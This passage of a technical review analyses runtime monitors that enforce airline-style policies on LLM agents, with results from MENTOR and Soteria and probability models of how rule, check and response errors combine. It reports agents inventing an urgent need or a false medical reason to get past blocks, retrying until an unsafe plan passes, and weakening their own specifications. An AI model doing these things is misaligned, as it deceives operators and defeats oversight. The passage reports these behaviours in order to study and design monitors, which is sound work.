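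The two studies also counted different things as violations. He et al. formalized only rules that a program can check from the tool calls, so a missing customer confirmation wouldn't necessarily count against their agents, but it would count against the small models in the other study. Both studies counted invented data, though in Soteria's case only where one of its formulas covered it.

The checkers also differed. Soteria uses a program that evaluates the formulas exactly, while the small models judged their own proposals under a prompt that exempted customer searches. After a rejection, the small models received a criticism, whereas Soteria's agents also had a plan for how to continue. The small models had a planner too, but nothing verified its suggestions.

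Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell from the contrast how much the verified plan contributed. He and colleagues added Soteria's parts in sequence on the airline tasks. With a plan but no monitor, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of tasks, but only 38% without breaking a rule. With the monitor added, it again completed 62%, all without a violation. Blocking therefore removed the violations without reducing the number of completed tasks, which is consistent with the plan helping agents recover. But the researchers didn't test the monitor without a plan, and an agent given only a precise reason for each block might have done nearly as well.

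### Telling the agent what to do instead

MENTOR provides better evidence about guidance, because Anand and colleagues compared it with a safeguard that blocks without suggesting an alternative. MENTOR translates each company manual into formal rules once. A program then treats each task as a game in which the agent chooses a tool call and the environment determines the result. At every position, the program marks the calls that break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and the calls that bring the agent closer to fulfilling its duties.

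While the agent works, MENTOR uses the marks in three ways:

- It blocks an unsafe call, quotes the rule from the manual and suggests a specific call that the rules allow.
- It runs a safe call and reminds the agent of any duties still outstanding.
- It refuses to let the agent finish early, up to the limit described above.

A suggested call may be a first step that the agent missed, such as checking the distance before booking a trip, or the agent's own call with corrected arguments that a solver finds. Suppose an employee asks for a short flight in business class, which the manual forbids without an urgent reason. MENTOR blocks the booking and suggests the same flight in economy.

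In this example, a plain refusal can cause a new violation. The booking tool rejected the request with a message that business class required an urgent need, and agents without a safeguard often responded by inventing such a need. AgentSpec blocked the original request in 13 of 20 runs but offered no alternative, and 5 runs ended with no flight booked.

Some agents don't follow written advice, so MENTOR can also change the probabilities from which the model picks each token of a tool call. If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, the new probability is proportional to

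$$\tilde p(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t \text{ can lead only to unsafe calls} \\ p(t) + \eta\, b_t & \text{if } t \text{ continues a helpful call} \\ p(t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the tests, $\eta$ was 0.5. The value of $b_t$ starts at 1 and grows each time the agent skips the helpful call. Suppose an airline agent would choose "cancel" with probability 0.6, "check the flown status" with probability 0.1 and other permitted tools with probability 0.3. MENTOR changes these values to 0, 0.6 and 0.3, then divides them by their sum, which gives the check a probability of about 0.67. Neither this method nor Agent-C's rewriting of a single call works with most commercial models.

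The table shows how often agents completed airline tasks on a single attempt while following the manual. The margins of error are about six or seven percentage points. DynaGuard, the language-model judge described earlier, explains its blocks but doesn't supply a checked alternative.

| Agent | No safeguard | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | MENTOR, written advice | MENTOR, changed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
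| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 24% | 35% | 40% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 46% | 37% | 51% | 75% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 (E4B) | 46% | 33% | 51% | 59% | 55% |
| Qwen3.6 (27B) | 63% | 39% | 60% | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47% | not tested | not tested | 65% | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | not tested | not tested | 67% | not tested |

DynaGuard made three of the four agents worse. On one task it blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the customer's confirmation for all of them. The comparison with AgentSpec is more informative, because Anand and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules with MENTOR's translation system. The large gains for Llama and Qwen3 therefore suggest that guidance matters, although AgentSpec also interpreted text more crudely, using keywords. A cleaner test would run MENTOR with its advice switched off.

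Agents that already did well gained less. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on a single attempt didn't change, but the share of airline tasks it completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 55% to 64%. With Qwen3.6, AgentSpec slightly outperformed MENTOR on two of the other three task sets. Llama often repeated blocked calls despite the written advice. On one set of 43 tasks, it succeeded in all five attempts on 9% of tasks with written advice and 42% with changed probabilities.

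These airline tasks were easier to guard than real customer service because the agent received the whole request at the start. Anand and colleagues state that MENTOR isn't suitable where an agent has to talk with people, because it checks only tool calls. An airline would need to extend MENTOR before using it with customers.

Guidance also depends on accurate rules and predicates. Claude Opus 5 wrote the formal rules in the main tests. With those rules, Qwen3 succeeded in all three attempts on 64% of tasks from a company's operations manual, compared with only 34% when Claude Sonnet wrote the rules.

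MENTOR also uses a language model to turn requests and free-text tool results into predicates. On the set of 43 tasks, Qwen3 succeeded in all three of its attempts on 80% of tasks when GPT-4.1 produced the predicates, but on only 2% when Llama 3.1 did. With no safeguard, Qwen3 met a harder standard, success in all five of its attempts, on 33% of the same tasks, so MENTOR with unreliable predicates was much worse than no safeguard.

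## Calculating the error of the whole pipeline

Even if each of three stages works at least 90% of the time, the pipeline can still let through one in five unsafe actions. The published rates for individual stages come from different tasks and models, so multiplying them would not describe any real system. The inputs below are therefore illustrative unless the text names a source.

### Multiplying the stages

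Suppose an agent proposes to cancel a reservation after the passenger has already flown the first leg. Engineers call a dangerous situation like this a hazard. For the pipeline to stop it as intended, three things have to go right:

1. The formal rule is right, so it forbids this cancellation ($S$).
2. The check is right and reports a violation ($V$). If the flown-status tool wrongly reports that the passenger hasn't flown, that counts as a failure here.
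3. The response works, so the cancellation doesn't go through and the agent doesn't achieve it in another way ($E$).

The conditional probability $P(V \mid S)$ is the chance that the check is right in cases where the rule is right. By definition it equals $P(S \cap V)/P(S)$, so $P(S \cap V) = P(S)\,P(V \mid S)$. The same step for the response gives

$$P(S \cap V \cap E) = P(S)\;P(V \mid S)\;P(E \mid S \cap V)$$

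Imagine 100 hazards. The rule forbids 90 of them, the check reports 95% of those 90, and the response works for 94% of the ones reported. The pipeline stops

$$0.90 \times 0.95 \times 0.94 = 0.80$$

or about 80 of the 100. This formula, the chain rule of probability, is exact however the failures are related, because each factor counts only the cases in which the earlier stages worked.

A wrong rule can also stop a hazard by chance. A rule that omits the flown-status check but keeps the 24-hour limit will still block the cancellation if the booking is a week old. If this happened for 3 of the 10 hazards for which the rule is wrong, the pipeline would stop about 83 of the 100.

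### Rates from separate tests

A company is more likely to have three rates from three separate tests, each on its own set of cases. Multiplying those rates assumes that the stages fail independently, meaning that a failure at one stage makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Without that assumption, the separate rates $p_S$, $p_V$ and $p_E$ give only a range:

$$\max(0,\; p_S + p_V + p_E - 2) \;\le\; P(S \cap V \cap E) \;\le\; \min(p_S,\, p_V,\, p_E)$$

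With separate rates of 90%, 95% and 94%, the stages fail on 10, 5 and 6 of 100 hazards.

| How the failures overlap | Hazards stopped out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No two stages fail on the same hazard | 100 − 10 − 5 − 6 = 79 |
| The stages fail independently | about 80 |
| The check and the response fail only where the rule is already wrong | 100 − 10 = 90 |

These limits are the Boole–Fréchet inequalities. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (Salako, 2025) describes them as the best possible for any finite number of events when only the probability of each event is known. To narrow the range, a company needs data on which failures occur together.

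Assuming that stages fail independently gives an estimate of the pipeline's reliability near the bottom of the range, because rare failures seldom coincide by chance. When every stage must work, the estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent Deployment* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, in which a care-home robot has three layers of protection. The first checks its plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policy, the second checks whether it may act in its current surroundings, and the third controls its movements. Their success rates are 95%, 90% and 92%. The lower limit for the whole system is then 77.0%, and multiplying the rates gives 78.7%. But if the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later,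 the second and third layers might succeed in 94% and 96% of the remaining cases, which raises the result to 85.7%. These numbers are illustrative, so they show that dependence between layers can matter but not how much it matters in practice.

Bensalem and colleagues also claim that strengthening one layer can't make up for a gap in another, but this is true only if the gap is large enough. In their example, the second layer's rate falls from 90% to 75%, which lowers the limit from 77% to 62%. Raising the other two layers to 99% brings the limit back only to 73%, and no improvement to them could restore it to 77%, because the system can't succeed more often than its weakest layer. If the second layer fell only to 85%, the same improvements would raise the limit to 83%, above the original 77%.

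The conditional rates in the exact formula are hard to measure. To estimate how often the response works, the airline can use only hazards for which the rule and the check were both right, so fewer cases remain at each stage. Bensalem and colleagues add that the steps of a run aren't independent samples, because each depends on earlier ones, and that a change of model requires new measurements. In the robot example, an error of four percentage points in the second layer's conditional rate would change the final figure by almost as much.

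Each stage also has to leave its own record. If one language model reads the policy, judges the action and decides what to do in a single step, nobody can tell whether a failure came from misreading the policy or from misjudging the action. The airline could still measure how often the whole system stops a hazard, but it wouldn't know which part to repair.

### Many rules and many steps

If a policy has $n$ rules and each is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is $p^n$. For 20 rules that are each 95% likely to be right, this is

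$$0.95^{20} = 0.36$$

This formula applies when the airline wants to know whether its whole formal policy is free of errors. A single customer's request may depend on only three of the rules, and the chance that those three are right is 86%.

The errors are probably not independent, because the same model usually translates all the rules and can misread every permission in the same way. Without independence, the chance that all 20 rules are right could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. The expected number of wrong rules is $20 \times 0.05 = 1$ whether or not the errors are independent.

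With much smaller error rates, the assumption that errors are independent hardly matters. If each rule is 99.5% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is at least 90% however the errors are related, because the chance of any error is at most 20 × 0.5% = 10%. Assuming independence also gives about 90%.

The chance of a false block also grows with the length of the plan. If a monitor wrongly blocks each safe step independently with probability $f$, it blocks at least one step of a safe $k$-step plan with probability $1-(1-f)^k$.

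| False blocks per step | 5 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 78.5% | 99.4% |

A monitor that correctly allows 99% of safe steps interrupts about a quarter of safe 30-step plans. To interrupt no more than 5% of those plans, it would have to wrongly block less than about 0.17% of safe steps.

The formula counts every interruption as a failure of the plan, so it overstates the failure rate if the agent can recover. Suppose the agent gets past three out of four false blocks, for example by repeating a check that the monitor had missed. The rate of false blocks that stop the plan then falls from 1% to 0.25% per step, and only about 7% of the 30-step plans fail.

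The independence assumption matters here too, because an exact monitor with an overly strict rule doesn't block steps at random. If the rule wrongly forbids one tool, the monitor blocks every plan that uses that tool and no others. If 1% of all steps in a set of 30-step plans are falsely blocked, the share of plans affected could range from 1%, if the blocks fall in as few plans as possible, to 30%, if no plan has more than one.

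Only dangerous steps can produce false passes, so a 30-step plan with one dangerous step gives the monitor only one chance to miss a violation. If a plan has five dangerous steps and the monitor catches each violation independently with probability 99%, it catches all five with probability about 95%.

### Random errors and wrong rules

A language model that judges an action may miss a violation on one run and notice it on the next. But an exact checker with a wrong formula gives the same verdict every time, so repeating the check doesn't correct the error.

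Suppose the rule is right with probability $s$, and a wrong rule always misses the hazard. When the rule is right, a language model that applies it misses the violation on a fraction $q$ of readings. The system has the model read the action $m$ times and blocks the action if any reading finds a violation. If the readings are independent, the hazard gets through with probability

$$(1-s) + s\,q^m$$

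| Readings | Misses if the rule is certainly right | Misses if the rule is 90% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 1% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10.1% |

The table uses $q = 10\%$. The second reading removes most of the random misses, but further readings cannot bring the last column below 10%.

The two kinds of error also differ in how the harm is spread. Suppose the airline's agent attempts 1,000 forbidden cancellations a year. If the checker has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, usually between 80 and 120 will get through. If the checker enforces its rule exactly but there is a 10% chance that the rule is wrong, there is a 90% chance that none get through and a 10% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is 100 in both cases, but an airline that could absorb 100 mistaken cancellations might not be able to absorb 1,000.

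In the second case, the 10% is the airline's uncertainty about one fixed formula. Watching thousands of similar conversations may not reduce it, but one well-chosen test trace might show whether the formula is correct. If the airline reuses its rules, as He and colleagues do, a correction also applies to all later tasks.

### What a clean verdict is worth

When a checker finds no violation, the airline needs to know how likely it is that the plan is unsafe anyway. Suppose that 10% of the agent's plans are unsafe and that the formal rule has an 80% chance of being right. The checker detects 99% of unsafe plans if the rule is right and 30% if it is wrong, and it passes 95% of safe plans in both cases. The expected results for 10,000 plans are as follows:

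1. There are 1,000 unsafe plans and 9,000 safe ones.
2. The right-rule case accounts for 800 of the unsafe plans. The checker misses 1% of these, so 8 pass.
3. The wrong-rule case accounts for the other 200. The checker misses 70% of these, so 140 pass.
4. Of the 9,000 safe plans, 8,550 pass.
5. In total, 8,698 plans pass and 148 of them are unsafe, which is 1.70%.

In general, if a share $u$ of plans is unsafe and the checker blocks a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the safe ones, then

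$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{u(1-d)}{u(1-d) + (1-u)(1-f)}$$

The overall detection rate combines the two cases, $d = 0.80 \times 0.99 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.852$.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Unsafe plans that pass | All plans that pass | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 148 | 8,698 | 1.70% |
| The checker detects every unsafe plan if the rule is right | 140 | 8,690 | 1.61% |
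| The chance of a right rule rises from 80% to 90% | 79 | 8,629 | 0.92% |
| A wrong rule detects 60% of unsafe plans instead of 30% | 88 | 8,638 | 1.02% |
| The agent makes half as many unsafe plans | 74 | 9,099 | 0.81% |

A perfect checker hardly reduces the risk, because 140 of the 148 unsafe plans pass under a wrong rule. Halving the chance of a wrong rule nearly halves the risk. Improving the agent's planning reduces the risk slightly more, even with the same rule and checker.

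The 1.70% rate is an average over two possibilities, so an airline with only one rule wouldn't see it. If the rule is right, about 0.12% of the plans that pass are unsafe. If it is wrong, about 7.6% are, which is not much below the 10% that were unsafe before any check.

The calculation supports the view of Dantas and colleagues that specification is the bottleneck, as long as the checker is nearly perfect when the rule is right. If the checker is weak, detection is the bottleneck instead. Suppose the airline's checker caught only two-thirds of violations when the rule was right, which is about Claude Opus 4.6's rate as a judge in Li and colleagues' test. If the other inputs stayed the same, 407 unsafe plans would pass. Guaranteeing that the rule is right would reduce this to 333, while catching every violation when the rule is right would reduce it to 140. An airline that uses a language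 model as its judge might therefore gain more from a better checker than from a better rule.

### When the response is the weakest stage

The share of unsafe plans among those that pass doesn't depend on enforcement, because enforcement begins only after a plan fails a check. The original checker flags 852 of the 1,000 unsafe plans, but this protects the airline only if enforcement works. Suppose enforcement fails for 40% of the flagged plans, for example because the system accepts the agent's proposal after three rejections or the agent achieves the same result with another tool. Then about 341 flagged plans do harm, in addition to the 148 that passed.

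| Change | Harmful plans that passed | Flagged plans that do harm anyway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 148 | 341 | 489 |
| The checker detects every unsafe plan if the rule is right | 140 | 344 | 484 |
| The chance of a right rule rises from 80% to 90% | 79 | 368 | 447 |
| The response fails for 10% of flagged plans instead of 40% | 148 | 85 | 233 |

Here, improving the rule prevents 42 harmful plans, while improving the response prevents 256. A better rule makes the checker flag more unsafe plans, but a weak response still lets many of them through. With these inputs, flagged plans cause more harm than passed ones if the response fails for more than about 17% of the unsafe plans it receives.

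The response also has to deal with the 450 safe plans that the checker blocks by mistake. If the airline sent every blocked plan to a member of staff, these would make up 35% of the cases. Refusing every blocked plan would give the response a perfect score on $P(E \mid S \cap V)$ but leave those 450 customers without service. The airline should therefore measure how often the response lets a wrongly blocked plan go ahead, as well as how often it stops an unsafe one.

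### Stages in series and redundant checks

The handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes series systems, which fail as soon as one part fails, from parallel or redundant systems, which can keep working with their remaining parts. The rule, the check and the response are in series, because all three have to work to stop a hazard. A plan verifier and a runtime monitor can be redundant, because either may catch a violation that the other misses.

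If redundant parts fail independently, the probability that all of them fail is the product of their failure rates. *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, gives the reliability of such a system as

$$R = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1 - R_i)$$

where $R_i$ is the reliability of part $i$. If the verifier misses 10% of violations and the monitor misses 5%, both miss only 0.5%.

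That figure depends heavily on the two checks failing independently. If the verifier also misses every violation that the monitor misses, 5% of violations get past both, which is ten times as many. For the three stages in series, dropping the assumption of independence lowered the worst case only from 80 hazards stopped to 79. Wrongly assuming independence is therefore much more dangerous for redundant checks, and two checks built on the same model or formula are likely to miss the same violations.

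A second check also changes the number of false blocks, depending on how the system combines the verdicts. The next table assumes that each check misses 10% of unsafe actions and blocks 5% of safe ones, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Unsafe actions that pass | Safe actions that the system blocks |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 5% |
| Two checks, either can block | 1% | 9.8% |
| Two checks, both must agree to block | 19% | 0.3% |
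| Three checks, at least two must agree to block | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The choice depends on the action, as it does with failing closed or open. The airline might block a cancellation if either of two checks flags it, but block a timetable lookup only if both do.

The three-check arrangement looks best overall, but that also assumes the checks fail independently. Salako derives limits on the failure rate of such voting systems when only each check's own failure rate is known. By his formula, a majority of three checks that each miss 10% of unsafe actions could miss up to 15%, more than one check alone would miss. This happens if each pair of checks misses a different 5% of the actions. Each check then misses 10% in total, but a second check shares every miss, so the majority is wrong each time.

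Two checkers that use the same formula provide redundancy only against checking errors. The formula is still in series with both, so both will pass any unsafe plan it allows. To protect against a wrong formula, the second checker has to use one derived from the written policy independently of the first.

Engineers who design protection systems for other critical equipment have met the same difficulty. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, state that nobody can assume that two software channels fail independently, so multiplying their failure rates isn't justified. There is an exception when one channel is simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse a pair in which channel A is ordinary software with some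 faults, while channel B is extremely simple and experts have examined it thoroughly. The probability that both fail is then at most

$$P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B is not perfect})$$

If B is perfect, the system doesn't fail. If B isn't perfect, the calculation assumes the worst case, that B fails whenever A does. The two channels' failures therefore don't have to be independent, because the second factor concerns whether B has any fault, which doesn't change from one hazard to the next.

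For the airline, A could be a language model that judges each cancellation and misses 10% of violations. B could be a short database condition that blocks a cancellation unless the reservation's flown status is "false". If experts are 95% confident that B can never let a forbidden cancellation through, at most $0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.5\%$ of violations should get past both. To count as perfect, B needs a correct reading of the rule and an accurate flown status as well as correct code. Each estimate also has to be sound on its own. If the same person misread the policy when writing the model's instructions and the database condition, both numbers would be too optimistic.

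## When one error causes or hides another

A language model that writes the plan, the formal rule and the verdict can misread the policy once and repeat the mistake in all three. Suppose it takes the cancellation condition "flown no part of it" to mean that the passenger hasn't finished her trip. It may then write a plan that tests only whether the last flight has left, a formula that requires this test, and a verdict that the plan satisfies the policy. A passenger halfway through her trip could then cancel it, and no stage would report a problem.

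### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using another company's model as the checker therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of those of the model it checks.

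Models agreed on wrong answers more often when the questions were about law, which resemble questions about a company's policy. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

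Random guessing may be too low a standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question attracted the same wrong answer. They also measured how similar the pair's writing was, by testing how well a compression program could shrink the two models' responses together. On their scale of agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar writing averaged 0.167 and the least similar pairs averaged 0.086. The link between similar writing and agreement was weak, and on six of the ten sets of questions it could have been due to chance.

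The corrected figure can also make a pipeline look safer than it is. If every model misreads a badly worded clause in an airline's policy in the same way, the plan and the rule will both be wrong, but the correction will treat their agreement as chance.

These studies measured only how models answer questions. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a new session. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a model that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

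When the model solved the problem again with its first answer hidden, it still gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. Larger models working with text may do better.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in text. Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, checking helped most when the checker came from a different family of models and least when a model checked its own work. Shared errors also occur in longer tasks. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined engineering programs that agents had tested but that later failed an outside evaluation. In 71 cases (28.5%), the program and the calculation used to test it shared an error or an unchecked assumption.

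### Separate sessions and separate models

A model can still find some of its own mistakes. *VeriHarness* (2026) gives several reasons. For example, a checker can spend a whole session on one claim and look up evidence that the first attempt left out. A model that fails to match reservation numbers while writing a ten-step plan may find the error when asked only whether the numbers match.

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) compared a builder's own tests with tests written in a separate session, using three small software services with 46 planted faults. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service from a specification and wrote tests for it. Another session of the same model, which hadn't seen the first session's conversation, then wrote its own tests. The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults, and the new session's tests detected 95.4%. When GPT-5.5, a model from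 another company, took the new session's role, its tests detected 85.1%, the same as the builder's.

However, the study can't show whether a new session corrects a shared misreading, because Claude's own programs were correct in all 15 runs. The problem was that Claude's tests left some behaviour unchecked. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is also limited, because the models may differ in ability as well as in their typical errors.

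*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found more benefit from combining models. The test used 30 programs and documents with 150 planted errors, all probably written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two new sessions of that model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one Claude session and one GPT-5.4 review together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The records of Claude's reviews don't include the original output, and Song excluded one set because its origin was uncertain.

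A stronger model's errors may also be harder for any checker to find. *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on advanced mathematics, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's answers. Because GPT-5 had the same trouble, blindness to its own mistakes doesn't fully explain Gemini's difficulty. Jin and colleagues' result is more convincing on this point because they accounted for differences between the models' errors.

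There is better evidence for using a new session than for using a model from a new company. A new session costs little more than an old one, and it at least removes the reasoning that led to the first mistake.

### A planner that keeps the plan and the rule apart

Someone writing a rule may copy an error from a plan they have already seen. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested models that wrote formal specifications from a requirement and a program that violated it. A correct specification would have exposed the faulty program. Only a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct, and about a quarter of all attempts succeeded. These figures don't show how many of the errors came from the faulty program, but they are a reason to write the rule without looking at the plan.

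Zuzuárregui and Carpin, in *As You Wish*, describe a system from the University of California, Merced, that keeps the two apart. It plans missions for farm robots, such as driving to a tree and measuring its temperature, from requests in English. It works in four steps:

1. One language model writes the plan, and another writes an LTL formula without seeing the plan.
2. The system compares the number of tasks in each. If they differ, it assumes that the formula is wrong.
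3. A program generates example runs that satisfy the formula. A third model, the arbiter, judges whether they match the request, and the system has the formula rewritten if they don't.
4. A model checker called SPIN tests the plan against the approved formula. If the plan fails, the first model rewrites it.

The two models that the paper describes as separate were both Claude Sonnet 4, run in separate sessions. The arbiter was GPT-5. The system succeeded in 63 of 70 attempts, with five attempts at each of 14 missions. It recorded 16 conflicts after step 2 and recovered from 10 of them.

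The experiment doesn't show that separation helped, because Zuzuárregui and Carpin didn't test a version in which one session wrote both the plan and the formula. They report that letting the two models share more information introduced bias, but give no measurements of it.

One mission also shows an error that separation couldn't catch. A farmer asked the robot to plant 300 feet of long beans in a field that measures about 285 by 275 feet. The models were given the field's boundaries, yet all five attempts counted as successes. The mistake was in the farmer's request, so a plan and a formula that matched it were both wrong. Stopping the robot would have required a rule from another source, such as "stay inside the field". The most natural way to write that rule uses an "always" operator, which the system's type of LTL formula lacks, but "stay inside until the mission ends" would have worked.

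Step 4 can also turn an error in the rule into an error in the plan. Suppose the airline used this system and its formula omitted the exception for business-class passengers. A correct plan to cancel a business-class booking on the third day would fail, and the planner would rewrite it to refuse the cancellation. The new plan would match the rule, and there would be no sign that the original plan was correct.

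### Retrying until a plan passes

Each retry is another chance for an unsafe plan to pass. Suppose 30% of the airline agent's plans are unsafe, and the checker passes 10% of those and 90% of the safe ones. If the agent writes a new plan after each rejection and these rates stay the same, the results are as follows.

| Plans allowed per task | Unsafe plan runs | Safe plan runs | No plan accepted |
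|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 63.0% | 34.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 84.4% | 11.6% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 91.7% | 3.9% |
| No limit | 4.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

The last row follows from the share of accepted plans that are unsafe:

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.10}{0.30 \times 0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.90} = 4.5\%$$

An airline might accept this exchange, since unlimited retries add 1.5 percentage points of unsafe tasks and 32.5 points of safe ones. The share of accepted plans that are unsafe also stays at 4.5% in every row. Lu and colleagues make the same calculation for language models that solve problems. With unlimited attempts, the share of correct answers approaches the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct. This prediction fitted their experiments better after ten attempts than after three.

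The calculation assumes that every task is equally risky, but unsafe plans probably cluster in certain tasks. Suppose the agent always writes a safe plan for 70% of tasks and always writes an unsafe one for the other 30%, perhaps because those customers want forbidden cancellations. With one attempt, unsafe plans still run in 3% of tasks. With nine attempts, the number that Soteria's eight retries allow, the share is

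$$0.30 \times (1 - 0.90^9) = 18.4\%$$

This assumes that each new plan has an independent 10% chance of passing, either because the checker's verdict varies or because the rule doesn't cover the new plan. An exact checker would reject the same bad plan every time, so the agent would have to change the plan to get it through.

Retrying also removes only the errors that the checker can detect. Suppose that 27% of the agent's plans skip the flown-status check, 3% check the wrong reservation, and the formal rule omits the reservation number. The checker rejects every plan that skips the check but accepts those that check the wrong reservation, so all the unsafe plans that run have the second fault. If the rejection message is only "check the flown status first", the agent may produce more of these plans, because checking any reservation satisfies the rule.

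The problem gets worse if the model can change the rule during its retries, because weakening the rule may be the easiest way to pass. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) describes a test in which a model writes a specification before it writes the program. The specification can't be changed while the model writes and repairs the program, so the model can't make the proof easier by deleting a promised result.

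A specification can also be empty from the start, so that proving a program meets it shows nothing in particular. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes a simple test for this in Dafny, the language that Soteria uses for its proofs. The program must guarantee at least one result, and that guarantee must refer to something defined in the specification. The test doesn't catch a definition that is always true.

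### False blocks and unfamiliar situations

An over-strict rule can cause errors as well as refusals. Dantas and colleagues argue that mistakes in specifying and enforcing rules compound, because a wrong rule can block the legitimate way to finish a task and the agent may then look for another way. If a rule wrongly stops an airline agent from cancelling a business-class booking, the agent might record a false medical reason to get the cancellation through.

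To explain why such failures might grow, Dantas and colleagues borrow a result by Ross and colleagues about imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in situations that the expert would also reach. A mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case, it has learned nothing about how to act there and gets every remaining step wrong. If the first mistake comes at step $t$ of $T$, it costs at most $T-t+1$ mistakes, so the expected total is at most

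$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The limit on the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T^2\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. With a 1% error rate, the limit is 2.1 mistakes in 20 steps and 8.2 in 40, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples it. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected totals would be 0.2 and 0.4.

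A false block could have the same effect as the first mistake, because an agent that has rarely seen a correct action refused may not know what to do next. If the monitor wrongly blocks a fraction $f$ of safe steps, replacing $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon + f$ gives a rough worst case. A 1% rate of false blocks would then double the limit.

Dantas and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, and none of the 38 studies they reviewed tested it. Three of its assumptions are doubtful for language-model agents:

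- The agent learned mainly from examples of smooth runs. An agent that also practised on refused calls and tool errors would find a block less unfamiliar.
- The agent can't recover. If it usually gets back on course within a few steps, the number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run, not to its square.
- The worst case is typical. The formula gives an upper limit, and the real number of mistakes may be far below it.

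Sah and colleagues' results also show little sign of an escalating failure, because nearly all of the verifier's rejections were isolated. But this is poor evidence either way, because the agents were weak and their verifier was unreliable. A direct test would insert false blocks at random points in otherwise identical tasks and count the mistakes that follow. If the hypothesis is right, early blocks should cause many more mistakes than late ones.

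### Runs with more than one kind of error

In Sah and colleagues' data, agents did worst when a verifier rejected an action and the environment returned an error in the same run. An environment error could occur, for example, because a tool call had the wrong format. Both problems occurred in 378 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier. Agents completed 21.3% of tasks with neither problem, 18.7% with only a rejection, 13.1% with only an environment error and 7.7% with both.

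If each problem reduced the chance of success by the same proportion whether or not the other occurred, the rate with both would be

$$21.3\% \times \frac{18.7}{21.3} \times \frac{13.1}{21.3} = 11.5\%$$

The observed rate is lower by about 14 of 378 runs. Sah and colleagues suggest that environment errors use up the agent's limited turns and confuse it, so it handles a later rejection less well.

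Harder tasks could produce the same pattern without either problem causing failure. The 1,980 runs came from arrangements with success rates from about 5% to 26%. In a simplified example with two groups of runs, the easier group succeeds 25% of the time and the harder group 5%. Errors are more common in the harder group but have no effect on success.

| Problems in the run | Observed success | Imagined share of easier runs | Success in the example |
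|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 21.3% | 80% | 21% |
| Rejection only | 18.7% | 70% | 19% |
| Environment error only | 13.1% | 40% | 13% |
| Both | 7.7% | 15% | 8% |

The cause could also run the other way, since an agent that is already failing may take more steps, giving it more chances to meet both problems. Comparing repeated runs of the same task with the same model would remove much of the difference in difficulty, and Sah and colleagues ran every task three times in each arrangement. But establishing the cause would require introducing the errors at random.

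### When a later stage corrects an earlier one

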